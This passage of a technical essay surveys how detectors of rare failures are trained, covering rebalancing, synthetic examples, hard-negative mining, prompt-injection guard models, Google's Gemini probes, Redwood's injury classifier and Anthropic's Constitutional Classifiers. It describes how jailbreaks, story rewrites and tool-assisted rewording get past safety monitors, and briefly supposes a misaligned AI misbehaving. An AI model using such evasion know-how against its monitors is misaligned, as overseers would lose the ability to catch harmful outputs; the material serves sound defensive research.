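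Real detectors won't do this well, because real transcripts are much more varied than the model's examples. In the model, ordinary cases share a clear signal that failures lack, and 1,750 examples are enough to learn it very precisely. Mor and Carmon's predictions held up fairly well for one kind of classifier on photographs, with 500 examples of the most common class and five of the rarest. They held up only partly for a fine-tuned neural network. When the signals differ in strength, margin adjustment can beat moving the threshold. Loss weighting may still have an effect if regularisation stops a probe from fitting its training data so closely.

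### Confidence in missed failures

One recent study suggests that rebalancing improves calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Too Sure to Be Safe*, tested detectors that look for signs of faults in computer logs. Without rebalancing, the detectors' average confidence when they were wrong was 0.996. Undersampling and oversampling reduced it only slightly, but loss weighting reduced it to 0.718 and lowered two standard measures of calibration error.

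However, the comparison reported those calibration errors only for faults. Any change that raises the predicted probability of a fault will appear to improve calibration on faults, even if it overstates the probability for everything else. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues criticise an earlier study of undersampling for the same mistake. The drop in confidence is also about what a constant shift in log odds would produce. Moving a single prediction from 0.996 to 0.718 takes a shift of 4.6, the same as weighting faults about a hundred times more heavily.

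A detector can be well calibrated and still miss a failure with high confidence. If one payment in a thousand is fraud, and a particular fraud looks exactly like an ordinary payment, 99.9% confidence that it is ordinary is correct. Li and colleagues are right that such misses are dangerous, because staff have no reason to look at them again. But lowering the detector's confidence in every ordinary-looking payment won't help staff find the frauds among them.

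### Do synthetic failures add information?

Giusti, Casu and colleagues (2026), in *Fraud Is Not Just Rarity*, question the common practice of training a generator on frauds alone and adding its output to the detector's training set. They argue that such a generator mostly reproduces the frauds it has seen, because it has no information about what separates frauds from ordinary payments. They tested this on a public Kaggle dataset of 284,807 European card payments from 2013, 492 of them fraudulent.

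XGBoost, another model built from many decision trees, had an F1 of 93.0% on the original data, and 92.4%, 93.2% and 92.5% with 50, 75 and 100 extra frauds from SMOTE. These differences are too small to mean anything, because the test set contained only 49 frauds and each one changed recall by about two percentage points. The same is true of the paper's own method, a generator that also learns from ordinary payments, whose best F1 with XGBoost was 93.7%. SMOTE seemed to help one model, a random forest, whose F1 rose from 90.6% to 94.6% with 100 synthetic frauds, but that gain also came from only a few test cases.

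Language models offer more, because they can draw on what they learned from other text. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this on email spam, but not on lies. They gave gpt-4o-mini one to ten real spam emails and asked it for realistic, varied new ones, up to five at a time. Each request also included the synthetic emails written so far. Their program rejected any batch that contained an exact duplicate.

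For the five best probes, doubling the number of failures in this way raised AUC by 0.026 and recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.104, roughly as much as doubling the number of real failures did. Expanding the set tenfold or twentyfold did worse, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the probes began to learn gpt-4o-mini's writing style instead of the features of spam. When they read the synthetic emails, they also found some that were very similar to each other, which a check for exact duplicates would miss.

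Tripling the failures worked best on average across all 13 probe designs, but the best amount depended on the design. Probes that compare each case with the average failure got much worse with heavy expansion, perhaps because many similar emails pull that average away from real spam. Probes that use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, kept improving even at twentyfold expansion. On text messages, expanding the email failures three- to fivefold tended to help.

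Spam is an unusually favourable test because gpt-4o-mini was probably trained on a lot of it and may have added information that the real examples didn't contain. A developer who wants more examples of a new kind of lie can't count on a model to add such information.

### Why copies can't supply an unknown kind of failure

Repeating every failure equally often keeps the proportion of each kind the same. If the bank in the earlier example repeats each of its 400 clumsy frauds and four well-hidden ones a hundred times, the well-hidden ones are still only 1% of the training failures.

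If the bank knew that clumsy frauds surface half the time and hidden ones 2% of the time, it could weight each clumsy fraud by 2 and each hidden fraud by 50. That would restore the true proportions, 800 clumsy to 200 hidden. But everything the detector learned about hidden frauds would still come from four cases. And weighting can't help with a kind of fraud that has never surfaced, because there are no cases to weight.

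Interpolation has a similar limit. A case that SMOTE creates between a fake-invoice fraud and a stolen-card fraud may resemble neither. Elor and Averbuch-Elor cite research showing that some of SMOTE's synthetic failures belong among the ordinary cases. A scam in which the fraudster persuades the customer to send the money may look so different from both known kinds that no case between them resembles it.

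A language model can write about kinds of fraud missing from the examples, but only if it can come up with them. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that a misaligned system more capable than people might be the only source of new examples of its own misbehaviour. Developers would then struggle to check whether those examples were realistic or varied. A system might also produce very repetitive examples of behaviour at the limit of its abilities.

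### Reweighting in small-perturbation adversarial training

Loss weighting can do much more harm when the classes are hard to separate. In *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) studied this in image classifiers trained to withstand tiny changes to their inputs, a method called adversarial training. They used five common classes with 5,000 training images each and five rare classes with 50 each. After normal training, average accuracy on the common classes was about twice that on the rare ones. After adversarial training, it was about 16 times that on the rare ones, and accuracy on three of the rare classes was zero.

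They then trained classifiers on 5,000 images of cats and 50 of horses. Under adversarial training, giving horses 150 times the weight raised accuracy on unaltered horse images from 0% to about 60%, but cut accuracy on cats from 100% to 60%. Under normal training, extra weight for horses reduced accuracy on cats only slightly.

Their explanation uses a simple model in which each class follows a bell curve in every feature. If the common class is K times as frequent and the rare class has weight w, the best boundary lies at a distance from the midpoint proportional to

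log(w ÷ K) ÷ S

where S measures how well separated the classes are. The weight moves the boundary without changing its direction, just as moving a threshold would. When S is large, the boundary moves only a little and crosses few cases. Adversarial training left the classes poorly separated, so the same weight moved the boundary a long way, through a region full of cats. At 60% accuracy on both classes the classifier was only slightly better than guessing, so the weighting had mainly exchanged errors on horses for errors on cats.

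## Which ordinary cases should the detector be trained on?

Undersampling discards ordinary cases at random, but a detector learns most from the ordinary cases that look like failures. Engineers can search for these hard negatives and train on them, which can reduce false alarms without making the detector miss more failures. But if many failures have gone unnoticed, some of the hard negatives are mislabeled failures, and training on them teaches the detector to miss similar ones.

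### Hard-negative mining

The usual way to find hard negatives is to let the detector pick them out by its own mistakes. Engineers call this hard-negative mining, and it has four steps:

1. Train a detector on the known failures and a random sample of ordinary cases.
2. Use it to score the remaining ordinary cases.
3. Add the cases that it wrongly flags to the training set, still labelled as ordinary.
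4. Retrain the detector, and repeat until it produces few new false alarms.

Suppose a bank trains its first detector on 400 frauds and 1,000 random payments. Few of those 1,000 customers were travelling, so the detector may learn that any large foreign payment is fraud. When the bank runs it on a million other payments, it flags several hundred made by holidaymakers. Once the bank adds these to the training set as ordinary payments, being large and foreign is no longer enough to separate fraud from ordinary spending, so the detector has to learn a better signal. This is the simplest form of the adversarial training loop, because the bank searches only ordinary cases it already has.

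### Why easy cases teach little

Many detectors learn by minimising the logistic loss. If the detector gives an ordinary case a probability p of being a failure, the loss is −log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to the log odds is p. A linear probe therefore adjusts its weights in proportion to

p × h

where h is the list of activations for that case. A supermarket payment with p = 0.0001 has almost no effect on the weights. A holidaymaker's payment with p = 0.8 has about 8,000 times as much, if the activations are of similar size.

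But there are so many easy cases that their small effects add up. A million cases at 0.0001 have a combined weight of 100, while 50 hard negatives at 0.8 have a combined weight of 40. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, dealt with an extreme version of this problem in programs that find objects in photographs. Such a program may examine 100,000 locations in each image, of which only a few contain an object. To stop the easy locations from dominating, they proposed the focal loss:

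focal loss = −(1 − p_t)^γ × log(p_t)

Here p_t is the probability that the detector gives to the correct label, so for an ordinary case it is 1 − p. Setting γ to 0 gives the logistic loss. With γ = 2, which worked best in their experiments, the loss is 100 times lower than the logistic loss for a case with p_t = 0.9, and about 1,000 times lower for a case with p_t = 0.968. For a misclassified case, it is at most four times lower.

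The scores here are average precision, which summarises precision over many levels of recall. The best class weighting scored 31.1 and the focal loss 34.0. With a larger network, the focal loss scored 36.0, against 32.8 for the best version of a mining method that trains only on the locations with the highest loss. That method ignores easy cases, whereas the focal loss gives them a low weight. Both networks learned from more than 100,000 photographs, so the advantage may not carry over to a probe trained on only a dozen failures.

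### The best sampling rate

Wang and colleagues, whose first two theorems showed that the number of failures limits accuracy, also worked out which ordinary cases to keep when there is room for only some of them. According to their Theorem 3, the best rate at which to sample an ordinary case with features x is proportional to

p(x) × ‖M⁻¹ġ(x)‖

The first factor, p(x), is the model's probability that the case is a failure. In the second, ġ(x) describes how the log odds for the case respond to a small change in each parameter, and M is a matrix that measures how much information the data hold about the parameters. If a(x) is the whole product, the variance that sampling adds is proportional to the average of a(x)² ÷ (sampling rate). For a fixed total number of cases, that average is smallest when the sampling rate is proportional to a(x). Engineers can also sample in proportion to p(x) alone,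 which is not optimal but is still better than random sampling.

The gain can be very large. In the earlier bell-curve example, where failures lay z standard deviations above ordinary cases on average, k random ordinary cases per failure gave a variance of 1 + (1 + z²)e^(z²)/k times the minimum. If engineers instead sample in proportion to p(x) and weight each case by the inverse of its sampling rate, the same theory gives

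1 + 1/k

for any z. At z = 2, ten ordinary cases per failure then do as well as about 2,700 chosen at random.

In this example, the ordinary cases that engineers keep follow the same bell curve as the failures, so a detector trained on them without correction would learn a slope of zero and could not separate the classes. Weighting each case by the inverse of its sampling rate solves this, but it gives the least weight to the most informative cases, and a case kept despite a tiny sampling rate can dominate the result. Wang and colleagues prefer to correct the log odds, as described earlier, and prove that this never gives a larger variance than weighting.

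Hard-negative mining as described above includes no such correction. It usually does less damage than in this example, because the original random sample stays in the training set, but it can still push the scores of suspicious cases too low. Theorem 3 also requires the true p(x). Engineers have to estimate it with a first model, and a model trained on five failures will be poor.

### Guard models and trigger words

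Some of the clearest evidence for training on hard negatives comes from guard models, which are detectors that screen text before a language model acts on it. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) studied guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions to make a language model abandon its task. Such attacks often contain words like "ignore", and several guards had learned to flag the word itself. They would flag a programmer's question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning.

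To measure this, Li and Liu built a test set of 339 harmless prompts, each containing one, two or three such trigger words. Meta's PromptGuard let through fewer than 1% of them, two other open guards let through about 5%, and ProtectAIv2 let through 57%.

They then trained their own guard and looked for its mistakes by giving it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, rather than scoring a large store of ordinary prompts. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the guard flagged was one it had wrongly learned to treat as a sign of attack. They asked GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless prompts using random combinations of the flagged tokens, added the prompts to the training set and retrained the guard from scratch. The table shows the results with and without these hard negatives.

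| Training set | Trigger-word prompts let through | Other harmless prompts let through | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| Basic + hard negatives | 89.4% | 84.7% | 71.6% |
| Basic + 435 extra attacks | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Basic + 435 extra attacks + hard negatives | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The extra attacks covered formats rare in the basic set, such as CSV files. They raised recall by about six percentage points but also made the guard more likely to flag trigger words in harmless prompts. Adding hard negatives removed that side effect and kept the gain in recall. Retraining from scratch was important. When Li and Liu only continued training the existing guard, it let through 68.1% of the harmless prompts with trigger words. A standard method for discouraging reliance on single words raised that figure to 86.7% but lowered recall to 65.5%.

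The improvement on trigger-word prompts may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the hard negatives and the test prompts from similar instructions. But the guard also improved on harmless prompts from other sources, though it still flagged 14% of them. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack and the guard flagged ordinary prompts at that same rate, fewer than one alarm in 180 would be real.

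Newer guards do much better on the same test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged none with one trigger word and 3.5% with three, and a few guards flagged no prompts. But a guard can flag few of these prompts and still miss most attacks. In Li and Liu's tests, Llama Guard 3 let through 99.7% of the trigger-word prompts but caught only 28% of attacks.

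### Google's probes for Gemini

Google uses probes to screen requests to its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) describes how Kramár, Engels and colleagues developed them. The failures in this study are requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to separate from ordinary cases because defenders ask about the same subjects as attackers.

Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short hard negatives by hand. They included questions about how a famous data breach happened, requests to check code for weaknesses and questions from students on security courses. The researchers also generated conversations that discuss security over several turns but never become malicious. The training data contained both kinds, along with ordinary prompts and attacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

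The researchers chose a threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. They would accept the detector flagging an occasional security question, but wanted it almost never to flag an unrelated prompt. The validation data contained no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 affected only the final comparison between methods.

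These weights apply to rates, not to numbers of cases. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten percentage points of missed attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a million prompts contain 1,000 attacks, and about 10,000 false alarms count as much as 100 missed attacks.

The table compares the probe the researchers selected with two versions of an attention probe. The last column shows Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify the prompt.

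| | Selected probe | Attention probe, short training prompts only | Attention probe, long training prompts added | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate** | | | | |
| Ordinary prompts, short | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary prompts, long | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Hard negatives, short | 6.7% | 10.1% | 7.0% | 14.1% |
| Hard negatives, several turns | 11.5% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 19.7% |
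| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
| Short | 8.6% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Inside long prompts | 3.0% | 87.9% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| Over several turns | 26.3% | 35.9% | 29.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 43.4% | 35.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe flagged short hard negatives almost ten times as often as ordinary short prompts, even though it had trained on hard negatives. The exact rate is uncertain because the percentages suggest the test included only 149 short hard negatives, ten of which the probe flagged. The researchers did not train a probe without hard negatives, so the results don't show how much the hard negatives helped.

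The rate also depends on the weight given to missed attacks. The researchers first set it to 1, and the same type of probe flagged only 2.0% of short hard negatives but missed 16.7% of short attacks. They raised the weight to 5 because methods were missing too many attacks.

Prompt length mattered far more than any of this. The attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 88% of attacks in long ones, which can run to a million tokens. Adding long prompts to the training data cut that to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe, also trained only on short prompts, missed 3.0%. It scores every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, so harmless text around an attack can't lower the score.

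Jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get it past safeguards, remained a weakness for every method. The hardest to detect were attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Methods that flagged less than 5% of ordinary prompts, short or long, missed 21% to 51% of these story attacks. One probe missed only 4%, but it flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts.

The researchers got their best results by using the probe for clear cases and sending the roughly 8% of prompts it couldn't classify confidently to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower weighted error than either method alone, although the error bars were wide. All these figures are for the Gemini 2.5 models, and newer models may perform differently.

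### When the hard negatives are undiscovered failures

Google's experts checked their hard negatives before training on them. Engineers who mine hard negatives from unchecked data assume that every case without a failure label is ordinary, which is least likely to be true of the highest-scoring cases.

Suppose a developer has a dozen confirmed lies and 100,000 transcripts that it treats as ordinary, 50 of which contain unnoticed lies. The first detector works fairly well, so 30 of those 50 are among its 200 highest-scoring transcripts. If the developer adds these 200 to the training set as hard negatives, 15% of them will be mislabeled, compared with 0.05% of all 100,000 transcripts. A random sample of 200 would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of the unnoticed lies.

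The retrained detector would then learn from 12 lies labelled as lies and 30 labelled as ordinary. A better first detector would make the problem worse. If it placed all 50 hidden lies in the top 200, a quarter of the mined cases would be mislabelled.

The focal loss makes such errors count for more. Under the logistic loss, a hidden lie that is labelled as ordinary and scores 0.9 adds as much to the loss as about 230 ordinary transcripts that score 0.01. Under the focal loss with γ = 2, it adds as much as about 1.9 million. Lin and colleagues point out that the focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which gives less weight to examples with large errors because their labels may be wrong.

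In *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, Yang, Liang and Carin (2020) removed 10% of the object labels from a set of photographs, so the training program treated those objects as background. The detector still learned to find many of them, because they resembled labelled objects in other photographs. But each time it trained on a photograph with missing labels, it became less likely to detect the unlabelled objects there. In one photograph where only a sofa had a label, the detector repeatedly found two monitors and a chair and then stopped detecting them.

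The damage was only partial, since detection of the unlabelled objects still rose over the first five passes through the data. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) also found that missing labels reduced performance only modestly. Both studies trained on many correctly labelled objects, which could offset the wrong labels. A developer with 12 correct labels and 30 wrong ones has too few correct labels to do this.

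Engineers train search engines on questions paired with passages that answer them, and mine hard negatives from the high-ranking passages that have no label. *RocketQA* (2020) checked the top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 questions by hand and found that many did answer the question. According to *Condenser* (2021), RocketQA's performance dropped a lot when it trained on mined passages without cleaning them. The Condenser model, which had better pretraining, improved when it trained on uncleaned passages that it had mined itself. Its developers suspect that a better model finds better hard negatives. So mining can help even when some cases are mislabelled, but an engineer can't assume that it will.

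### Checking the highest-scoring cases

The most direct solution is to have someone check the mined cases before training on them. In the example, reading 200 transcripts would uncover 30 new lies, while finding that many at random would take about 60,000 transcripts. The developer would then have 42 known lies instead of 12. If errors scale with one over the square root of the number of failures, the extra lies would nearly halve them. Singh, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Mining Minority-class Examples With Uncertainty Estimates*, use a similar process to find examples of rare classes. They rank unlabelled cases by how unusual the model's outputs are, send the top ones to human labellers and retrain the model.

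Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, tested ways to handle mislabelled hard negatives in data for search engines. They used GPT-4o-mini to flag mined passages that actually answered the question, and the more accurate GPT-4o to check those passages. More than half of the questions in MS MARCO, a widely used collection with about 25 hard negatives per question, had at least one mislabelled passage, compared with about 3% in another collection.

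They then trained a small search model on four versions of the data and tested it on seven collections that it hadn't trained on. With the wrong labels left in, it scored 0.425 on a scale from 0 to 1. Discarding every question with a mislabelled passage gave 0.423, and discarding only the mislabelled passages gave 0.431. Relabelling those passages as correct answers gave 0.445. With a larger model, discarding the mislabelled passages lowered the score from 0.441 to 0.433, but relabelling them raised it to 0.454. Relabelling probably works best because it also adds new positives, which a developer with few failures needs most.

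Leaving out the highest-scoring cases takes less work. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes a method that picks negatives of moderate difficulty, which are less likely to be unlabelled positives. In the example, the developer could skip the top 200 transcripts and train on the next 1,000. That would avoid the 30 hidden lies but also lose the 170 real hard negatives that cause the worst false alarms.

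Checking works only if the checker can recognise a failure. GPT-4o can read a passage and judge whether it answers a question, but a successful lie may look honest to both people and models. Evidence from outside the case can help. *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018) ran a face detector on every frame of a video. The researchers treated a detection as a false alarm if nothing matched it in the surrounding frames, and as probably real if it persisted across frames. A bank could similarly mine only payments old enough for customers to have had time to dispute them.

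### Treating ordinary cases as unlabelled

Another approach is to stop assuming that cases without a failure label are ordinary. Yang and colleagues use a loss designed for positive and unlabelled data, which relies on a simple identity. If a share π of the unlabelled cases are failures, then

average over unlabelled cases = π × (average over failures) + (1 − π) × (average over ordinary cases)

Engineers can't compute the average loss over ordinary cases directly, because they don't know which cases those are. But they can calculate it from the other two averages. If L₊ is the loss when a case has the label "failure" and L₋ is the loss when it has the label "ordinary", the total to minimise is

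π × (average L₊ over known failures) + (average L₋ over unlabelled cases) − π × (average L₋ over known failures)

The middle term treats every unlabelled case as ordinary, and the last term subtracts the penalty that this wrongly puts on hidden failures. Training a flexible model can push the difference between these two terms below zero, so Yang and colleagues set it to zero whenever that happens.

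This loss improved Yang and colleagues' object detectors on several datasets. On part of OpenImages, a large dataset in which many objects have no label, average precision rose from 33.6 to 36.6. But the method needs a value for π, which they estimated from the share of locations that the detector scored above 0.5. That estimate would be unreliable for a developer whose detector was trained on a dozen lies.

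The loss also treats the known failures as a fair sample of all failures. In the example, π is 0.0005, so the last term subtracts the penalty for 50 hidden lies that resemble the known ones, but only 30 of the hidden lies do. The formula subtracts nothing for the other 20, which are in a region with no known lies, so training still teaches the detector not to flag them.

Yang and colleagues also found that, for the same number of labels, detectors trained on fewer photographs with every object labelled did better than detectors trained on more photographs with some labels missing, even when the new loss was used to train on the incomplete labels. A developer who can check only a few thousand transcripts may therefore do better to train on those alone than to add many unchecked ones.

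## Does training on attackers' successes make a detector more robust?

Mining hard negatives finds false alarms among cases that engineers already have. Somebody usually has to try to get past a detector to find the failures it misses. Training on successful attacks makes similar attacks harder. There is much less evidence that it helps with failures from other sources, and training only on successful attacks can make a model worse elsewhere.

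### An injury detector under attack

Ziegler and colleagues tested the adversarial training loop at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, and a detector had to reject that sentence if it introduced a new physical injury. The researchers chose this task because people can recognise an injury without special training.

Their first detector was a small language model trained on 166,210 snippets, each consisting of three sentences and a continuation. About 10% of them contained an injury. The team then attacked the detector in three rounds:

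1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand while watching the detector's score. They could submit a snippet if they believed it contained an injury and the score was below 5%. This round added 1,492 training snippets.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten snippets, and the team kept the paraphrases that the detector let through. This added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This added 4,904.

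Contractors then labelled all of these snippets. They found injuries in 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites, 46% of the handwritten snippets and 21% of the paraphrases. Without this check, the team would have trained the detector on nearly 10,000 harmless paraphrases labelled as injurious.

The team trained four detectors to measure the effect of each round, one without any attack data and one after each round. Each time they added attack snippets, they removed the same number of original ones, so all four detectors learned from 166,210 snippets. In the last training set, 11% of the snippets came from the attacks.

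| | No attack data | All three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a new miss, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a new miss, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Misses among 2,447 injuries in ordinary snippets | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless ordinary snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Training on the attack data roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool the detector, with or without the tool. Performance on ordinary snippets changed little. Of the two intermediate detectors, one missed three injuries and rejected 27% of harmless snippets, and the other missed two and rejected 28%.

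The detectors missed few injuries largely because their threshold was very low. Each one rejected any snippet it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. They rejected about a quarter of the ordinary test snippets, but only 2.4% of those snippets contained an injury, so about nine in ten rejections were mistakes. This did little harm to the stories, because the language model could write another sentence, and readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as the unfiltered ones. The same rejection rate would be too high for a bank screening its customers' payments.

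The remaining failures also seemed less blatant. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each detector without knowing which detector they had fooled. The most blatant attack on the first detector described a character who had lost a hand, while the most blatant one on the last detector only implied that a character's father had died earlier. Attacks that fooled the last detector worked almost as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining weaknesses were there before the adversarial training.

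### The team's reassessment

Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), gave a more critical account that September in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and he wrote that they had fallen well short. Random sampling still turned up failures, and adversarial training had not made them rarer. A colleague using the rewriting tool took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the detector gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

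The detector had also learned little from the attacks. At a 50% threshold, it let through more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites it hadn't trained on, although most contained injuries.

dmz suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the detector learning telltale signs of the contractors' snippets. Many contractors had found a simple tactic and used it over and over, and the team updated the detector only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites. The instructions also told contractors to push the score as low as possible, which led them to write borderline injuries instead of blatant ones. The post recommends rewarding blatant failures and retraining after every small batch, so that attackers have to find new tactics.

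The searches may have taken longer because the detector had become better at recognising injuries, or because it had learned to recognise the style of these particular attackers. To find out which, the team needed to test it on injuries from another source, and the team's ordinary test had too few misses to show a difference.

### Writing questions with and without a model to fool

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues ran this kind of test as a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), although on models that answer questions, not on detectors. They showed workers the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles and asked for five questions about each, with the answers marked in the text. They randomly assigned each worker to write questions that would fool the language model BERT, questions that would fool another model, ELECTRA, or ordinary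 questions with no model involved. All the workers saw the same passages and received the same base pay, but those with a model to fool could double their pay through bonuses. The workers wrote more than 150,000 questions in all.

The researchers then built training sets of equal size from the three groups. For the workers facing a model, they made one set from the questions that had fooled it and another from a random sample of all the questions these workers wrote.

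The table shows average results for RoBERTa, a third language model, trained on questions written to fool BERT. The figures are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one. The adversarial test sets come from an earlier project in which people wrote questions to fool other models, and the outside datasets cover subjects such as news, trivia and biomedicine.

| Training questions | Three adversarial test sets | Twelve outside datasets |
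|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Sample of all attempts to fool BERT | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Only the attempts that succeeded | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| 23,100 existing questions | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Existing + ordinary questions | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| Existing + sample of all attempts | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Existing + only successful attempts | 36.9 | 42.2 |

Training on successful attacks instead of ordinary questions raised the score on other people's attacks by more than eight points, but lowered it on the outside datasets by about six. RoBERTa also did worse on the outside datasets when trained on the existing questions plus successful attacks than on the existing questions alone. BERT did significantly better on nine of the twelve outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions than on successful attacks, and by more than ten points on six of them.

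Training on the sample of all attempts worked much better. It matched training on successful attempts on the adversarial tests and came within about a point of training on ordinary questions on the outside datasets. The gap is that small partly because one of the outside datasets, DROP, is itself adversarial, and without it ordinary questions lead by 2.6 points. Even so, the failed attacks were worth keeping. A bank in the same position would train its detector on the attempted frauds it caught as well as those it missed.

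The workers' choice of questions helps explain the losses. The researchers held out 1,130 questions from each set. Of these, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", but only 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT did. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers earned few bonuses for asking about them. A model trained on the successful attacks was therefore trained on few questions about dates.

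The same thing can happen to a detector. Let a(x) be how often attackers try a failure with features x, and m(x) the chance that the current detector misses it. Then

share of successful attacks with features x ∝ a(x) × m(x)

Surfaced failures are mostly ones that people notice easily, whereas successful attacks are mostly ones that the detector misses, so the attacks can fill gaps in the surfaced failures. But the attacks don't include failures that the attackers never think of, for which a(x) is zero. They also include almost no examples of failures the detector already handles well, for which m(x) is close to zero, so a detector trained only on successful attacks could lose the ability to catch those.

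### Twenty rounds of attack

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round against models that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested whether many rounds would do better. In their task, a model reads a paragraph and decides whether a statement follows from it. They used only ten paragraphs so that the model could improve quickly.

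Three groups of workers each wrote 550 statements a round for 20 rounds. The first group had no model to fool, the second faced a fixed model, and the third faced one that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. Other workers checked the labels, which left about 7,000 statements per group.

The main test used 979 new statements about the same ten paragraphs. The researchers and five outside experts wrote them without a model to fool, so the test didn't favour either adversarial group.

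The model trained on the third group's statements got 84.4% right and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter got about 79% right. People got 93.2%. But ordinary statements produced the better model for the first four rounds, and adversarial ones cost about twice as much each. Adversarial statements worked better only later, once the benefit of adding more ordinary ones had levelled off. They also helped ALBERT, a language model that none of the workers had faced, but reduced its errors by only 16%.

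Retraining the model seems to have led workers to write more varied statements. The third group used more distinct word pairs than the ordinary group (25,600 compared with 23,300), and its statements were longer and less similar to each other. The statements written against the unchanging model were slightly more alike than the ordinary ones, perhaps because workers could reuse a trick that worked. Both adversarial groups' statements also contained fewer clues to their labels. A model that saw the statements without the paragraphs could guess 75% of the labels in the ordinary group but about 70% in the other two.

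### Rounds, variety and ordinary data

These results conflict less than they seem to. Wallace and colleagues found their improvement on new statements about the paragraphs used in training. On two outside datasets, the models from all three groups did about as well as each other and the model they had all started from. So 20 rounds of attacks gave no clear advantage on unfamiliar material, but did no harm.

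The number of rounds probably explains part of the remaining difference. Ordinary data was better in the early rounds of the 20-round study, which fits the losses Kaushik and colleagues found after one round. But retraining the model can't be the whole explanation, because statements written against the unchanging model also beat ordinary ones in the end. Wallace and colleagues collected hundreds of statements about each paragraph, enough for even a repetitive group of attackers to cover much of what one could say about it, but real frauds and lies can vary far more.

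Ordinary training data probably mattered too. Every model in the 20-round study was trained on three large collections of ordinary examples before it was trained on any attacks. In the question-answering study, adding existing questions to the successful attacks raised RoBERTa's score on the outside datasets from 38.0 to 42.2, still below the 46.6 it reached without the attacks. The injury detector, whose training set was 89% original snippets, got no worse on ordinary text.

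Mixing in ordinary data therefore limits the damage, but the right proportion is unclear because none of the three studies varied it systematically. An engineer can find it only by testing on ordinary cases and on failures from other sources, because tests on the attackers' own cases will keep making it look better to train on more attacks.

The two language studies tested models that had to find an answer or judge a statement, not detectors, and neither task involves a rare class, a threshold or a base rate. A detector that loses six points of accuracy might be missing more failures, raising more false alarms, or both, and these errors have different consequences.

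### Safeguards trained on generated attacks

Recruiting people to attack a detector is slow, but language models can now write many of the attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used this approach to protect its Claude models from jailbreaks. The failures to detect in this case are requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and answers that give that help.

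The developers began with a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model wrote requests and answers about both kinds of subject, and software then translated them, reworded them or applied known jailbreaks to them. The developers trained one detector on the requests and another on the answers. Most of the training data were generated examples that had never fooled a detector.

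They tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on it, though this estimate is very uncertain. An attack counted as a success on a question if the answer had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reported attacks succeeded on all ten questions, but nine succeeded on more than six.

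The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website, so the result is hard to apply to a practical detector.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on software-generated jailbreaks, including 5,681 that used techniques absent from the training data. The success rate of these unseen jailbreaks fell from 86% without the detectors to under 5% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. No human attackers tried to break this version, so its resistance to people who adapt to it was untested.

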